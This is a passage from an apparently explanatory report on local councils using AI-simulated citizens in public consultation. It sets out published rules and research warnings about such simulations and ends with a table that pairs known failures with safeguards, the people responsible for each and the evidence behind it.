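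Novelli and colleagues consider simulations "poor substitutes" for focus groups that try to discover what matters to people, which is more or less what planners want from a simulated first round. However, they also allow simulations to generate hypotheses for internal use, and a concern that residents will check is a hypothesis. The council would stay within their rules if it used the list of simulated concerns only to decide what to ask. Moving the planters because of the list would be a real decision, so the council would need real people to correct the list first.

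They propose several safeguards against misuse within a party, where rival factions may keep running simulations until one gives the answer they want. One team should commission each simulation and another should interpret it, and someone inside the party should be able to demand another simulation or a human group. High-stakes uses need an outside audit. A council could adopt the same rules, and could make it harder to select a favourable answer by logging every run, including those whose results it didn't like.

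Novelli and colleagues also rule out some uses entirely, including simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party. The nearest equivalent for a council would be simulating a local residents' group to work out how to discredit it.

Their least familiar warning is that staff who stop running groups with real people gradually lose the ability to tell polite agreement from real support, or to notice what a silence means. Keeping an expert on staff doesn't help if nobody asks for her judgment. Research on automation has found since the 1980s that unused skills decay, but nobody has measured this among planners or campaign staff who use simulations.

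This advice is for parties, which have no legal duty to run a focus group. Councils often have legal duties when they consult residents, and following the matrix would not fulfil them. The matrix also can't address a concern raised by Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University. She told Karpas that if leaders learn what the public thinks from AI and then reflect it back, people's shared sense of reality will have something artificial at its core.

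### Professional and official guidance

Professional guidance has concentrated on AI that handles real people's responses. The Consultation Institute is a British body that trains and advises people who run consultations. Its *AI in Public Consultation* asks authorities to state where they used AI, explain how humans checked it, preserve minority views and show how the public's input affected the decision. It expects public bodies to issue statements on their use of AI routinely. These rules are sensible for simulated citizens too, but the Institute also wants each theme to be traceable to the exact words people used, and a simulated concern can be traced only to a prompt.

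The OECD's list of AI tools does not include simulated citizens, so for now the clearest warnings about them come from the people who build and test them.

*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) tested synthetic respondents on questions about preparing for disasters. The best versions came within roughly one point of real people's answers on a five-point scale. One point is a lot on such a scale, since it can separate someone who supports a road closure from someone who doesn't care. The paper recommends using synthetic respondents to design a survey, for instance to see whether a question produces varied answers, but not to analyse opinion.

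*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tries to make simulated samples more varied and reliable, but cautions against using them in place of surveys, especially for groups under-represented in training data. It also warns that people could use simulated publics to test manipulative messages or pass off synthetic opinion as real. Jang and colleagues say their results are a reason not to let simulated participants stand in for the public in policy decisions.

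These warnings deserve some weight because they come from researchers who have an interest in making the method look useful. They agree that simulation should help prepare the questions for people to answer.

### Matching safeguards to failures

The evidence that simulations fail is much stronger than the evidence that any particular safeguard works. Researchers have repeatedly found that simulations give wrong percentages and miss concerns, but they have rarely tested a remedy in a real consultation. Several of the safeguards below are still worth adopting because they take little time. Labelling an entry takes seconds, and asking an open question first adds a few minutes to a meeting. The protected budget costs more and has the weakest evidence, but without it there may be nobody to carry out the other safeguards.

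| Known or feared failure | Safeguard | Who carries it out | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list misses concerns and steers residents towards its own | Ask open questions first, and show the list afterwards | Consultation staff | Good evidence from surveys that lists steer answers, but no trial in a consultation |
| Most entries may match nothing that residents would say | Have people with direct knowledge confirm, correct or reject each entry | Residents, clinic staff, drivers and others | Low precision on federal rules shows the need; nobody has tested the check itself |
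| Readers take counts of personas for public opinion | Publish no counts, and survey a random sample if numbers matter | The author of the report to councillors | Strong: Jang and colleagues found average errors of 29 points |
| Simulated text gets mixed up with real responses | Keep a separate record, label every entry and leave it out of all totals | The officer who manages the consultation record | Fake responses have swamped a real consultation, but no trial of labels |
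| Residents don't know that a simulation influenced the draft | Disclose it in the consultation document, with the briefing and instructions | The public body | The Consultation Institute recommends disclosure for other uses of AI; its effect on trust is unknown |
| Officials trust a realistic simulation too much | Have someone independent check it, and log every run | A reviewer who neither commissioned nor supplied it | Officials in the stadium project stopped questioning theirs; Luo and colleagues propose the remedy but did not test it |
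| The simulation stereotypes marginalised groups | Involve them before building it, or leave them out and say so | The council, with organisations the groups choose | Good evidence of flattening, but only argument for the remedy |
| Outreach shrinks because a list already exists | Protect the engagement budget, and book visits before running the simulation | Councillors and the finance director | None yet, because nobody has measured displacement |
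| Staff lose the skill of listening to people | Keep the same staff doing interviews and meetings | Managers | Research on automation in other fields, applied by Novelli and colleagues |
| Officials dismiss a new point as "already considered" | Publish an account of what changed, what didn't and why, with an answer to each point | The body that makes the decision | Aarhus findings already require it for major environmental decisions; no trial of its effects |
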